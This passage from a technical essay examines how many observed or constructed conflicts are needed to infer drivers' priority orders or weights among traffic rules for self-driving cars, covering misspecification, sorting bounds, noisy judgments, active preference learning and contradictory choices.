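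The discount factor matters so much here because the floor stays dirty forever. On the van street, raising it to 0.999 increases the penalty for four seconds over the line only from $3.94\,w_B$ to $3.99\,w_B$, and the value of $w_C$ at which the driver switches from waiting to crossing falls only from 0.43 to 0.40. An observer who doesn't know how a demonstrator discounts the future should therefore rely on conflicts that end quickly. For people, any single discount factor is probably wrong anyway. Skalse and Abate cite a large body of research suggesting that people do not discount at a constant rate.

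A mistaken belief can distort the inferred weights just as badly. Suppose a driver gives equal weight to the norm against crossing the line and the norm against holding up traffic, and waits because she thinks the cyclist has a 30% chance of leaving each second. The real chance is 10%. An observer who assumes she knows the real chance will infer that $9.17\,w_C \le 3.94\,w_B$, which means she gives the norm against crossing the line more than twice the weight of the norm against holding up traffic.

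An observer whose list omits a relevant norm will attribute its effect to the wrong one. Suppose the driver's weights are 1 for A and 0.1 for C, and squeezing past the van carries an extra penalty of 0.5 because she might scratch her car. The total penalty is 1.2 for waiting and 1.4 for squeezing past, so she waits. An observer who hasn't considered scratches attributes the whole decision to the cyclist's safety. If soft plastic cones narrow the lane next time, the observer will predict that she waits again, but she will squeeze past because the penalty for doing so is now only 0.9.

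The observer also has to know how each norm's severity score grows with the size of the violation. Switching from meters to feet makes no difference, because the weights adjust, but changing the shape of a score can change the predicted choice. For example, the driver waited 12 meters short instead of passing 0.9 meters too close. If both violations were halved and scores were proportional to distance, she would still wait. But if the clearance score grew with the square of the shortfall, halving the shortfall would cut that score to a quarter, and she might pass. A strict priority order avoids this problem as long as outcomes are certain.

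Skalse and Abate study which errors an observer can make about a demonstrator and still rank all policies correctly. An observer who assumes that the demonstrator favors better actions but doesn't always choose them can be wrong only about how random the choices are. If the observer needs to identify only the best policy, one common version of this assumption also works for any demonstrator whose most frequent action in each state is the best one. An observer who assumes perfect choices can make neither error. Under any of these assumptions, the observer generally needs the correct discount factor and transition probabilities.

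Small errors in measuring behavior can also produce large errors in the reward. If 51 of 100 drivers cross, the softened rule implies that crossing has a slightly higher reward than waiting. If 49 cross, it implies the reverse, so two almost identical records lead to opposite policies.

An observer cannot reliably infer a demonstrator's mistakes from the same behavior used to infer their priorities. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that an algorithm will always allow some degenerate explanations if it learns rewards and mistakes together and prefers simple explanations. An observer who suspects a mistaken belief needs separate evidence, such as the driver's account of what she expected the cyclist to do.

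*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a more encouraging result: when demonstrators are slightly mistaken about the objective, a reward learned from them transfers to new environments about as well as their own behavior does. This requires that a single reward, close to the true one, explain what they do in every environment. That is true of a driver who cares a little too much about the line, but may not be true of one who misjudges cyclists, because her error disappears on a street without any. The result also excludes demonstrators who never choose at random.

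## How many conflicts are needed to fix an ordering

Even if a driver ranks her rules in a strict order and her choices could reveal all of it, an observer still has to see enough of those choices to infer the order. The number needed depends on how many rules there are and, even more, on who picks the conflicts.

Helou and colleagues used 14 rules to score drives. We assume for now that every conflict between these rules is clean, so that each of the two options breaks exactly one rule, the two rules differ, and the driver always breaks the less important one. Each choice then shows which of the two rules ranks higher.

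### Fourteen rules, two at a time

Fourteen rules form $14 \times 13 / 2 = 91$ pairs. An observer who saw a conflict for every pair would know the order, but many of the choices would be redundant, because if A outranks B and B outranks C, the observer can infer that A outranks C.

A learner who chooses the questions can do much better. There are $14! = 87{,}178{,}291{,}200$ strict orders. Each question has two possible answers, so in the worse case at least half of the remaining orders are consistent with the answer. After $q$ answers, at least $14!/2^q$ orders may remain, so the learner can be sure of narrowing them to one only if $q \ge \log_2(14!) \approx 36.3$, which means at least 37 answers.

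This is the same problem as sorting 14 numbers by comparing two at a time, and the true minimum is 38 comparisons, according to the *Sorting numbers* page of the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. The extra question arises because no sequence of pairwise questions splits the remaining orders evenly enough every time. *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements* (Stober and Weiß, 2022) recounts how exhaustive computer searches settled such cases. For 14 elements, a search proved that no method can guarantee a sort in fewer comparisons than the Ford–Johnson algorithm from 1959.

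Checking a suspected order takes fewer conflicts than finding one. It requires only the 13 conflicts between neighbors in the order, because all the other rankings follow from those. None of the 13 can be left out, because swapping two neighbors would not change the outcome of any other clean conflict.

An observer who can't choose has to wait for those 13 pairs to turn up. Suppose each new conflict is equally likely to involve any of the 91 pairs. The first of the 13 arrives after 91/13 = 7 conflicts on average, the next after another 91/12, and so on:

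$$\frac{91}{13} + \frac{91}{12} + \dots + \frac{91}{1} \approx 289$$

The last pair alone takes 91 conflicts on average to come up, although by then it is nearly the only one the observer could still get wrong. Repeats account for much of the total, but even if no pair came up twice, the observer would have to see about 85 of the 91 pairs on average, still far more than 38.

### Conflicts between several rules

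Few real conflicts are this simple. The average drive in Helou and colleagues' dataset broke four rules, so a comparison of two drives usually sets several rules against several others. Riggle, in *The Complexity of Ranking Hypotheses in Optimality Theory*, writes the result of such a comparison as a single condition: at least one rule favoring the chosen option outranks every rule favoring the rejected one.

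How much a conflict reveals depends on which option the driver chooses. Suppose she can either cross the solid line, or stay in her lane and speed past a cyclist with too little room. If she speeds past, the line rule must outrank both the cyclist rule and the speed limit. If she crosses the line, at least one of those two rules must outrank the line rule, but her choice does not show which. The line rule ranks first in a third of the possible orders of the three rules, so speeding past eliminates two thirds of the orders, while crossing the line eliminates only one third.

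A learner who chooses the questions can put the same number of rules on each side, which makes both outcomes equally likely at the start. Booth, Chevaleyre and colleagues, in *Learning conditionally lexicographic preference relations*, use such questions to find the top rule by repeated halving. With four rules, the first question sets two against two, and the answer shows which side contains the most important one. The learner then finds the second and third rules in the same way. For 14 rules this takes up to 41 questions, compared with 38 for the best pairwise method. No mixture of the two kinds of question could guarantee the full ordering in fewer than 37, because each question has only two possible answers.

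Random conflicts between many rules are much worse for learning the bottom of the order. Suppose each rule has an even chance of telling two options apart, and favors either option equally often. To learn which of the two lowest rules ranks higher, the observer needs a conflict in which all 12 higher rules tie and the lowest two pull in opposite directions. The chance of that is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{12} \times \tfrac{1}{8} = \frac{1}{32{,}768}$$

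The order of the top two rules affects the outcome of one conflict in eight. An observer who has the bottom two rules the wrong way round will mispredict only one conflict in 32,768. LORI struggled with the lowest of ten ranked rewards because the order of low-ranked rules so rarely affects the outcome.

### Partial orders and priorities that depend on context

Allowing some pairs of rules to have no ranking makes the problem much larger. The published counts are hard to compare, because they count different things:

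| What is counted | 14 rules | 19 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Strict orders | $8.7 \times 10^{10}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ |
| Partial orders without ties | $9.8 \times 10^{22}$ | more than $10^{35}$ |
| Ways to give each pair one of three labels | $2.6 \times 10^{43}$ | $3.9 \times 10^{81}$ |

Helou and colleagues say that there are "up to" $3^{n(n-1)/2}$ rulebooks for $n$ rules, which is the formula in the last row. It counts every way of marking each pair of rules as "first above second", "second above first" or "neither". Most of these are not rulebooks, because they contain circles such as A above B, B above C and C above A. The formula also has no separate label for equal rank, which a rulebook distinguishes from having no ranking, so two rules have four possible rulebooks although the formula gives three. For 14 rules the formula gives a huge overestimate, since the true number, including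 ties, is about $1.2 \times 10^{23}$. That number follows from another formula and a list of values in OEIS's *Number of partially ordered sets ("posets") with n labeled elements*.

Chang and colleagues cite the same page for their figure of more than $10^{35}$ orders of 19 rules, so they are counting partial orders without ties. The figure is correct but low. The page's last value is $2.4 \times 10^{35}$, for 18 elements. Each of the last three values is more than a thousand times the one before, so the number for 19 should be above $10^{38}$.

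With yes-or-no answers, finding one partial order among $9.8 \times 10^{22}$ takes at least 77 questions. If the learner also accepts "neither" as an answer, each answer may reveal more, but the worst case is 91 questions, one for each pair. This happens when a person answers "neither" every time, which leaves the learner no rankings to combine by transitivity. The learner can't skip any pair, because a partial order may rank just that pair and leave all the others unranked.

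Priorities that depend on context take even more questions to learn. Booth and colleagues give the example of a shopper for whom color matters more than the disc drive in a laptop, but less in a desktop. In their model, the order of the remaining attributes can depend on the values of the more important ones. For 14 yes-or-no attributes, this raises the number of questions from about 37 to about 12,000. If driving priorities could vary this freely, nobody could learn them by asking, so a practical method has to assume that only a few features of a scene affect the order.

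### Predicting choices without knowing the whole order

A self-driving car needs to choose correctly in the conflicts it meets, and learning to do that may take less data than recovering the whole ordering. Learning theory has two ways to measure how much data is needed.

A mistake bound limits how many wrong predictions a learner can make if it predicts each choice before seeing it, whatever order the conflicts come in. For constraint demotion, the linguists' method of moving rules down through tiers, Riggle gives a bound of $(k^2 - k)/2$ mistakes with $k$ rules, or 91 mistakes with 14 rules. Each mistake moves at least one rule down a tier, and no rule moves below its true place, so the total number of moves is at most $0 + 1 + \dots + 13 = 91$.

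A learner can improve on this by predicting whichever outcome the largest number of still-possible orders would give, as *Counting Rankings* (Riggle, 2008) proposes. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of those orders, so with 14 rules the learner can make at most $\log_2(14!)$ mistakes, or 36. Over 1,000 conflicts it would be right at least 96.4% of the time, even if it never learned the full order. Counting the orders is manageable for 14 rules because the calculation can work through the 16,384 possible sets of rules instead of the 87 billion orders.

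The other measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of conflicts for which every pattern of outcomes fits some order. For clean conflicts among 14 rules, it is 13. If the rules are numbered 1 to 14, the 13 conflicts between 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and so on can each go either way independently. Any 14 clean conflicts must link some of the rules in a closed loop, and some pattern of outcomes would then make the priorities run in a circle, which no order can fit.

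Riggle proves that the limit of $k - 1$ also holds when conflicts involve several rules. Schmitt and Martignon reach a similar result for lexicographic strategies. With $n$ cues, the VC dimension is at least $n - 1$ if only the order is unknown, and exactly $n$ if the learner must also work out whether each cue counts for or against an option. For norms, this direction is known, since breaking a rule always counts against an option.

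The VC dimension is also a lower bound on any learner's worst-case number of mistakes. Someone could present the 13 linked conflicts one by one and declare each prediction wrong, so no method can guarantee fewer than 13 mistakes.

It also gives a sample size. Suppose a learner outputs any order that fits $m$ random conflicts, and wants its error rate on new ones to be below $\varepsilon$, with a chance of failure of at most $\delta$. A general formula that Riggle quotes says that it never needs more than

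$$m = \left\lceil \frac{4}{\varepsilon} \Big( d \ln \frac{12}{\varepsilon} + \ln \frac{2}{\delta} \Big) \right\rceil$$

conflicts, where $d$ is the VC dimension. With $d = 13$, an error rate of 10% and a 5% chance of failure, that is 2,638.

For 14 rules, simple counting gives a much lower figure than the VC formula. An order that is wrong at least 10% of the time fits $m$ random conflicts with probability at most $0.9^m$. There are $14!$ orders, so the chance that any order this inaccurate fits all $m$ conflicts is at most $14! \times 0.9^m$, which falls below 5% at $m = 268$. At this error rate, the VC formula would give the lower number only with more than a billion rules. The formula does show that the data required grow in proportion to the number of rules, while the number of orders grows much faster.

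The 268 conflicts are only slightly fewer than the 289 random clean conflicts that reveal the entire order on average. But that average assumes that all 91 pairs come up equally often, while the guarantee for 268 holds for any mix of conflicts, including one in which some rules almost never conflict. The guarantee applies only to new conflicts from the same mix, so it doesn't cover a car that learned its order in the suburbs and then drives downtown.

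### Judgments that are sometimes wrong

If each judgment is right only three times in four, repeating the question and taking the majority answer improves accuracy. Under the binomial distribution, the majority is right 92.9% of the time with seven judgments and 95.1% with nine.

For other error rates there is a general bound. If each judgment is independent and right with probability $q$, the chance that the majority of $m$ judgments is wrong is at most

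$$e^{-2m(q - 1/2)^2}$$

so $\ln(1/\eta) / \big(2(q - \tfrac12)^2\big)$ judgments are always enough to get that chance down to $\eta$. The bound is cautious. It asks for 24 judgments where nine will do. But it shows the trend, which is that halving the margin above chance roughly quadruples the number of judgments.

A learner who asks 38 questions nine times each collects 342 judgments, but the majority answer will be right on all 38 only about 15% of the time. To get the whole order right with 95% confidence, the learner can limit the chance of a wrong majority on each question to 0.05/38, or about 0.13%. That takes 31 judgments per question, or 1,178 in all.

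Stopping early when the answer is clear saves more than half of these judgments. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) describes a rule that updates the odds after each judgment and stops once they are high enough. If three in four judgments are right, each one multiplies or divides the odds by three, so the rule stops once one answer leads by a fixed number of judgments. A lead of three is right 96% of the time and takes 5.6 judgments on average, compared with nine for a majority vote. For the whole order, the learner needs a lead of seven on each question, which takes about 14 judgments per question, or 532 in total.

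Gu and Xu also work out the least that any method needs for a long list. If each judgment is wrong with probability $p$, sorting $n$ items almost surely correctly takes about

$$\left( \frac{1}{I(p)} + \frac{1}{(1-2p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{p}} \right) n \log_2 n$$

judgments, and no method can do better. Here $I(p)$ is the information in one judgment, measured in bits. The first term is the cost of finding the order, and the second is the cost of making sure that every pair of neighbors is the right way round. A judgment that is right three times in four carries only 0.19 bits, so it takes more than five of them to match one reliable answer. For 14 rules the formula gives about 350 judgments, though it is exact only in the limit of long lists and is no more than a rough guide here.

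All of this assumes that errors are independent. A driver who misjudges a clip once will probably misjudge it the same way the next day, so asking her nine times is little better than asking her once. Gu and Xu note that if a learner can compare each pair only once, no method can reliably recover the exact order, however small the error rate.

The other doubtful assumption is that every question is equally hard. Helou and colleagues collected about 24 judgments per pair, which is plenty if people pick the better option 75% of the time. But in 180 of their 1,682 pairs, the majority was 60% or less. If people pick the better option only 55% of the time, it takes about 270 judgments for the majority to be right 95% of the time.

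### The cost of learning weights

To compare fourteen weights, an analyst needs to learn only 13 ratios, because scaling all the weights together makes no difference. Suppose the analyst picks one rule as a reference and knows that every other rule's weight is between a hundredth of the reference weight and a hundred times it. The analyst can vary how badly each option breaks its rule and ask, for example, whether 0.8 meters over the line is worse than ten seconds of held-up traffic. A well-chosen question halves the range of possible ratios on a logarithmic scale. Six questions per ratio, or 78 in total, bring each estimate within 10% of the true value. Nine per ratio, or 117 in total, bring it within 1%.

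When the analyst designs the questions, learning weights to a useful precision takes about two or three times as many conflicts as learning a strict order. The gap is wider with random conflicts, because the range of possible weights then shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of conflicts seen, instead of halving with each one. If the trade-offs are spread evenly over the logarithmic range, and each involves the reference rule and one other, 10% precision takes about 1,250 conflicts and 1% about 12,000. A strict order is known exactly once every pair of adjacent rules has been seen in conflict.

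For prediction, however, learning weights may take hardly more data than learning an order. Bane, Riggle and Sonderegger (2010), in *The VC dimension of constraint-based grammars*, study grammars that weight their constraints instead of ranking them, and find the same VC dimension of $k - 1$. The bound of 2,638 conflicts therefore also applies to weights. The lower figure of 268 does not, because it depends on the number of orders being finite, and there are infinitely many sets of weights.

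### Grouping rules

Ranking fewer things is the most effective way to reduce all these numbers. Chang and colleagues put their 19 rules into seven groups, and every rule in a higher group outranks every rule in a lower one, so a single clean conflict between rules from two groups settles the order of those groups.

| | 19 rules | 14 rules | 7 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 171 | 91 | 21 |
| Neighboring pairs | 18 | 13 | 6 |
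| Fewest answers if the learner chooses (lower bound) | 57 | 37 | 13 |
| Random pairs needed, on average | 598 | 289 | 51 |

The last figure assumes that every pair of groups comes up equally often. For seven groups the lower bound of 13 is achievable.

The rules within each group still need an order. Chang and colleagues set it by principle, for instance by ranking rules that protect pedestrians and cyclists above similar rules about vehicles. A learner could also find the order by asking questions. If 14 rules came in seven groups of two, 13 questions would order the groups and seven more would order the rules within them, for a total of 20 instead of the 38 needed without the groups.

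That saving comes from an assumption about the driver, not from evidence. Seven groups of two allow $7! \times 2^7 = 645{,}120$ orders, or one in 135,135 of the possible orders of 14 rules. If the driver's order is not one of these, because she ranks one rule far below its partner, no number of conflicts will lead the learner to it. The learner can notice the problem only if some of the driver's choices fit none of the allowed orders, and a learner who asks only the 20 questions will never see such a choice.

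## Why everyday behavior contains few informative conflicts

The estimate that 289 random conflicts reveal the order of 14 rules assumes that every pair of rules conflicts equally often. On real roads, a few mild conflicts come up constantly and the most serious ones hardly ever do, partly because good drivers act early to prevent them.

A driver traveling at 10 meters per second who needs one second to react and then brakes at 8 meters per second squared stops in 16.25 meters. If a pedestrian steps out 14 meters ahead, she has to hit him or swerve over the solid line. If she had noticed him at the curb and slowed to 8 meters per second, she could have stopped in 12 meters, and a recording would show only a small drop in speed.

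The table applies the same idea to 10,000 hours of driving, with made-up rates.

| Conflict | Would arise if nobody acted early | Share drivers prevent | Left to observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the line or hold up traffic | 20,000 | 50% | 10,000 |
| Cross the line or crowd a cyclist | 1,000 | 90% | 100 |
| Hit a pedestrian or hit a car | 10 | 99% | 0.1 |

Early action raises the ratio of the mildest conflicts to the most serious from 2,000:1 to 100,000:1. At these rates, an observer would have to watch an average of 100,000 hours of driving to see one driver choose between a pedestrian and a car. *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations* (Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues, 2024) lists 11 collections of recorded traffic. The largest, at 1,667 hours, would contain about 17 conflicts of the second kind and almost certainly none of the third.

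The drivers who end up in grave conflicts are also unusual. Suppose one driver in ten is careless and prevents only 94.5% of potential grave conflicts, while everyone else prevents 99.5%. The average is still 99%, but the careless drivers account for 55% of the grave conflicts that remain. If careless drivers also care less about the rules, the inferred priorities will be closer to theirs than to most people's.

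### Violations in recorded traffic

Kurenkov and colleagues cut four of these collections into 11-second scenes and measured how often road users broke fixed limits. The ranges below cover all four.

| Violation | Share of tracked road users |
|---|---|
| Faster than 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) | 0.84–6.34% |
| Over a solid line | 0.04–1.76% |
| Under 2 seconds from a collision | 0.00–0.42% |
| Within 1.5 m of a pedestrian at a crossing | 0.00–0.12% |
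| Within 1.5 m of a cyclist to the side | 0.00–0.04% |

Most of the line crossings were also slight. The median distance over the line was between 11 and 24 centimeters, depending on the collection, whereas the driver on the van street went 80 centimeters over. One collection showed vehicles more than 3 meters over the line, which Kurenkov and colleagues attribute to errors in the vehicles' recorded size or direction. When the true rate of crossings is a fraction of a percent, such errors could make up a good part of the count.

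The cyclist figure is low mainly because few drivers in the recordings came near a cyclist. In three of the four collections, at least a quarter of the side distances to nearby cyclists were under 1.5 meters, though not all of those drivers were overtaking.

The choice of denominator matters just as much for lane changes. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle and colleagues checked recordings of busy merges in Germany and China against traffic rules written in linear temporal logic (LTL). Unsafe lane changes took up almost none of the recorded time, because a lane change counts for only an instant. But about one lane change in four left too little room for the vehicle behind. Drivers followed too closely about 8% of the time in Germany and 4% in China. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) similarly reports that drivers in Waymo recordings often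 sped and did not strictly keep a safe distance.

### Was there a way to obey every rule?

All these figures count violations. No one appears to have published a measurement of how often two traffic rules conflict. To measure this, an analyst would have to check whether the driver in each violation could have obeyed every rule. If so, the rules did not conflict.

Inferred weights can be badly distorted when drivers break a rule even though they could have followed all of them. A fully compliant drive has a total violation of zero, so it scores better than a drive that breaks a rule under any set of positive weights. The softened choice rule can treat the violation as a mistake, but if most drivers speed on an empty road, the best-fitting weight for the speed limit is zero. The model would then predict that drivers also ignore the limit when it conflicts with other norms.

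The obvious fix is to add the motive that the analyst left out. If the list of norms includes one against wasting time, speeding on an empty road becomes a conflict between that norm and the speed limit. The number of conflicts in a recording therefore depends on the list of norms as well as on the traffic. Some rules make every trip a conflict, which makes the test useless. For example, the comfort rules that Chang and colleagues use add up all of a car's acceleration, so no car can pull away from a stop without violating them a little. The test makes sense only for rules that a driver can fully obey, such as a limit on acceleration.

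Legal texts can themselves contain conflicts. German law gives traffic on a motorway the right of way over traffic joining it, but where a lane ends, drivers in the continuing lane must let the others in one at a time. Esterle and colleagues call these rules contradictory because the law makes neither an exception to the other. Yet both drivers can comply if the one with the right of way makes room. If she refuses, the other may neither force his way in nor stop on the motorway, so he faces a genuine conflict, at least if waiting for a gap counts as stopping.

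To look for a compliant option, the analyst has to plan a new drive through the recorded scene. This requires a map, the positions of everyone nearby, and the limits of the car's brakes and steering. The analyst also has to guess how other people would have responded, since the recording shows only their responses to what the driver did.

The analyst must also decide when the new drive starts and how fast the driver can react. Once the pedestrian has stepped out, a driver who needs a second to react has no compliant option. A machine that brakes at once still has one, because it can stop in 6.25 meters. The driver also had one a few seconds earlier. Even if better driving would have avoided the conflict, her choice between the pedestrian and the line is still evidence of how she ranks them at that moment.

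If a planner finds a drive that complies with every rule, the rules did not conflict. But a compliant drive may exist even when the planner finds none, since methods like those that Penlington and colleagues compare can stop before they find the best drive. To prove a conflict, the analyst has to show that every drive the car could have made breaks a rule. One way is to compute a region that is guaranteed to include every position and speed the car could have reached, then show that at some moment every point in it breaks a rule.

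### Making conflicts on purpose

Researchers can avoid most of this work by asking for pairwise judgments. If an annotator compares two clips, each showing a violation of a different rule, her answer is informative even if a fully compliant drive was possible. Helou and colleagues built some scenarios by hand. For others, they generated many candidates in a traffic simulator and picked those that showed trade-offs between rules.

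The designers therefore decided how often each conflict appears, and a priority order that fits their mix well may fit real driving less well. Even in this collection, violations of lane keeping and vehicle clearance were the most common, while collisions and violations of pedestrian clearance were much rarer. Annotators may also think the car should have braked, but they can't say so when the only options are two kinds of swerve.

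Collision reports are a source of real conflicts. Chang and colleagues took reports on self-driving cars from the California Department of Motor Vehicles and summarized each in a paragraph. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to turn each paragraph into a program in Scenic, a language for describing traffic scenes. This took about 30 seconds per scene, and most programs needed only minor corrections by hand. A Scenic program gives ranges for quantities such as speed and braking force, so each report yields many variants of the same accident.

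The 27 scenes they built this way are subject to the selection effect described above, because near misses and conflicts that someone prevented never lead to a collision report. Collision reports also omit details that the language model has to fill in. Chang and colleagues say the model still makes mistakes with complicated positions and behavior, which determine whether a compliant option existed.

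Automated search goes further by seeking out rule violations. Chang and colleagues ran two driving programs through these 27 scenes and 200 more ordinary ones, trying 30 combinations of speeds, distances and other settings per scene. After each run, the search used the violations found so far to choose the next settings. The programs broke at least one rule in 76.6% to 99.3% of runs, depending on the program and the type of scene.

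Those percentages reflect how the programs drive more than how often rules conflict. In ordinary scenes without pedestrians or cyclists, one program broke a rule in 76.6% of runs and the other in 96.9%, so many violations were probably avoidable. In one scene, a car going straight through an intersection met an oncoming car turning left. In one run it failed to yield and crashed, and in another it swerved off the road. Braking earlier might have avoided both outcomes, though Chang and colleagues interpret such cases as trade-offs among rules.

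A search for genuine conflicts would have to solve a harder problem:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \min_{\tau \in T(\theta)}\; \sum_i v_i(\tau)$$

Here $\theta$ is the setup of the scene, $T(\theta)$ is the set of drives possible in it, and $v_i$ is the violation score of rule $i$. The scene is a conflict if every possible drive has a total violation score above zero. Each run took about 20 seconds, so testing one program in all 227 scenes would take about 38 hours if run sequentially. Trying a thousand alternative drives for every run would take more than four years. A search that maximizes violation will also favor freak accidents, which may be poor evidence of how people rank rules in scenes they could meet.

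A driving simulator puts a person in a constructed conflict between norms, so the researcher observes a choice instead of an opinion. The obvious weakness is that the choice can't hurt anyone. Participants may also come to expect emergencies after the first few and drive more cautiously than usual.

### Choosing the next question

Once researchers can construct conflicts, they can use active learning, which means choosing each conflict based on the answers so far. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that keeps a probability distribution over possible weights. For each question, the method constructs two simulated drives and asks a person which they prefer. It designs the drives so that either answer will rule out as much of the distribution as possible. In a driving simulation, it found the right weights faster than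 methods that did not choose their questions or did not construct new drives.

Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, report that the early version took 79.2 seconds to generate each driving question. They cut this to about 5.5 seconds by choosing ten questions at a time and trying to make them different from one another. Choosing in batches generally takes more questions, because the method cannot use an answer to improve later questions in the same batch, but it still worked better than choosing questions at random.

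Ten people then answered 150 questions each about a simulated car. The method had to learn four weights, for lane keeping, speed, heading and collision avoidance, and about 70 answers were enough for sensible steering at a fixed speed. Four weights have three independent ratios, so the earlier estimate of six questions per ratio would give 18 questions if the answers were perfectly reliable and the questions were the best possible.

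Ruling out as many weights as possible has a flaw, which Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, prove. A question with two identical options gets the highest possible score, because the method is completely unsure which one the person will pick. In practice it often produces options that are nearly identical, such as whether a robot should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 meters per second. They propose choosing the question with the largest information gain instead:

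$$I = H(q) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(q \mid w)\big]$$

The first term is how uncertain the learner is about the answer $q$, in bits. The second is how uncertain the person would be, averaged over the possible weights $w$. Asking the person to compare two clips in which the driver crosses the line by 40 and 41 centimeters would score about $1 - 1 = 0$. Asking whether the driver should squeeze past the cyclist or wait would score close to $1 - 0 = 1$, if half the plausible weights favor each option and the person is sure of the answer.

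In tests with 15 people on simulated tasks and 12 on a real robot, participants found the new questions easier. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behavior the robot learned from these questions. Bıyık and colleagues add a rule to stop when no remaining question is worth asking.

The clearest figures on questions saved come from Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2019), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions*. They studied factory robots with 26 to 52 user-defined constraints, such as one-way roads and areas to avoid. Many different weights lead to the same best path, so their method tries to rule out paths instead of weights. With simulated users who answered correctly about 90% of the time, it found the right path within 30 questions in 70% of trials, compared with 40% for the approach of Sadigh and colleagues. In the median trial,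 its confidence in the right path passed 50% at question 17, while the older approach was still below 20% after 30. That saves at least 13 questions over another active method, but the comparison doesn't include random questions. The method also finds only the best path for one trip, which takes far less information than estimating 52 weights.

Active learning skews the data toward questions whose answers the current model predicts with the least certainty, so a model's accuracy on those questions is a poor guide to its accuracy on the road. The method also favors questions that separate one set of weights from another. If people follow a strict order, or priorities that change with the scene, it may never include a question that would reveal this. Adding some random questions would guard against both problems but would increase the number of questions needed.

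Recordings of everyday behavior can still reduce the number of questions people need to be asked. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi et al., 2019) combined demonstrations with preference comparisons, which was more efficient in simulation than using comparisons alone. For traffic, an analyst could estimate the common trade-offs from recorded driving and ask people only about conflicts that the recordings lack.

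### Judging a clip and driving a car

The standard objection to all these judgments is that people who watch a video may not choose as they would at the wheel. Helou and colleagues acknowledge that comfort and speed are hard to judge from a simulation. Some answers also seem to result from the simulation itself. Of the ten people who judged drives for Bıyık and Sadigh, one preferred collisions to leaving the road, and another thought some collisions were near misses and acceptable for the sake of speed. People may also be judging how they want a self-driving car to drive, rather than how they would drive themselves. Karagulle and colleagues cite evidence that the two tend to differ, which matters for deciding whose priorities to use.

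Defenders of using people's judgments as evidence can reply that behavior in real emergencies reflects reflexes rather than priorities. The driver has 1.4 seconds before she reaches the pedestrian, and she needs the first second to react. What she does in the remaining 0.4 seconds may depend on where she was looking and how she was holding the wheel. I find this argument convincing for sudden, grave conflicts, for which almost no recordings exist anyway.

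It does not apply to the van street, where the driver can stay behind the cyclist and think for as long as she likes. For slow conflicts like that one, recorded behavior is plentiful and is better evidence than an opinion about a clip. Researchers could also use slow conflicts to test the judgments, by showing drivers clips of mild ones they have already faced on the road and checking whether their answers match what they did. If they don't match, it would be hard to trust drivers' answers about pedestrians.

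## Combining choices that contradict one another

On Monday a driver crosses the solid line to get past the van and the cyclist, but on Thursday, with the same van and cyclist in her lane, she waits. No strict order of her rules explains both choices. The softened choice rule and LORI can attribute one of them to chance, but other explanations lead to different predictions about what she will do on Friday.

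Suppose an observer has recorded 20 such trips, and she crossed on 10 of them.

| Explanation | Where her choices should vary | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| She makes random errors | In easy and hard conflicts alike | Repeat a conflict in which one option is clearly worse |
| Her weights make the two options almost equally bad | Only in close conflicts | Make one option worse and see whether she settles on the other |
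| The observer left out part of the context | Between scenes that differ in some feature, but not within them | Repeat the conflict with that feature fixed |
| She changed her mind | Between an earlier and a later period | Sort the choices by date |

Studies of preferences in general list similar causes of contradictory choices. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) lists options too alike to tell apart, errors of observation, and several underlying preferences acting at once. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) lists response errors and preferences that depend on the person's state.

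Random errors could explain a record of 19 to 1 but are unlikely to explain an even split. If the options are almost equally bad, a modest change in the situation should have a large effect on how often each is chosen. In the earlier example, the driver was equally likely to cross or wait when $w_C$ was 0.43 times $w_B$. If a longer van would keep her over the line for eight seconds instead of four, the softened rule (with $w_B$ and $\beta$ both 1) predicts that she will wait about 98% of the time.

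An observer can easily find missing context that seems to explain contradictory choices but fits them only by chance. Perhaps she waits whenever the van stands just before a blind bend. But if the observer has only six trips and 50 recorded features, each as likely to be present as absent, there is an 80% chance that the presence or absence of at least one feature matches all her choices by luck, so the observer has to test the feature on new trips.

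Dates can be strong evidence of a change in priorities. If ten crossings and ten waits were arranged at random, they would fall into two unbroken blocks only about once in 92,000 times. An observer who ignored the dates would infer that she finds the two options equally bad, which would be wrong for both periods.

When people state their norms in words, a program can use fixed rules to handle a change of mind. In *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, a later statement overrides an earlier one about the same behavior wherever both apply. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* also handles statements of different scope. If a woman forbids anyone to share her medical records and later lets her husband know her prescriptions, she has made an exception. If she first insists that her children know about her health conditions and later forbids sharing any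 medical records, the earlier norm lapses. A choice has no stated scope, so the driver who waits on Thursday may have made an exception for that day or changed her general view.

### What repeated questions reveal

The best data on repeated choices come from medicine. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Each patient had eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. They analyzed answers from 404 people who completed at least three sessions of 60 questions each. Six of the questions came up twice in every session, with the features and patients reordered each time.

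On average, people changed their answer to a repeated question 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. They were most consistent when seven features favored one patient and one favored the other, and less consistent when the weights fitted to their other answers gave the two patients similar scores. Both results suggest that many reversals happened because the choice was close, since careless slips would be about as common on easy questions as on hard ones.

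The evidence that people changed their minds was weaker. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and the models agreed less the further apart the sessions were, though the correlation was only −0.12. Noisy answers would make the models disagree, but they would not make the disagreement grow with time, so the trend probably reflects some real change.

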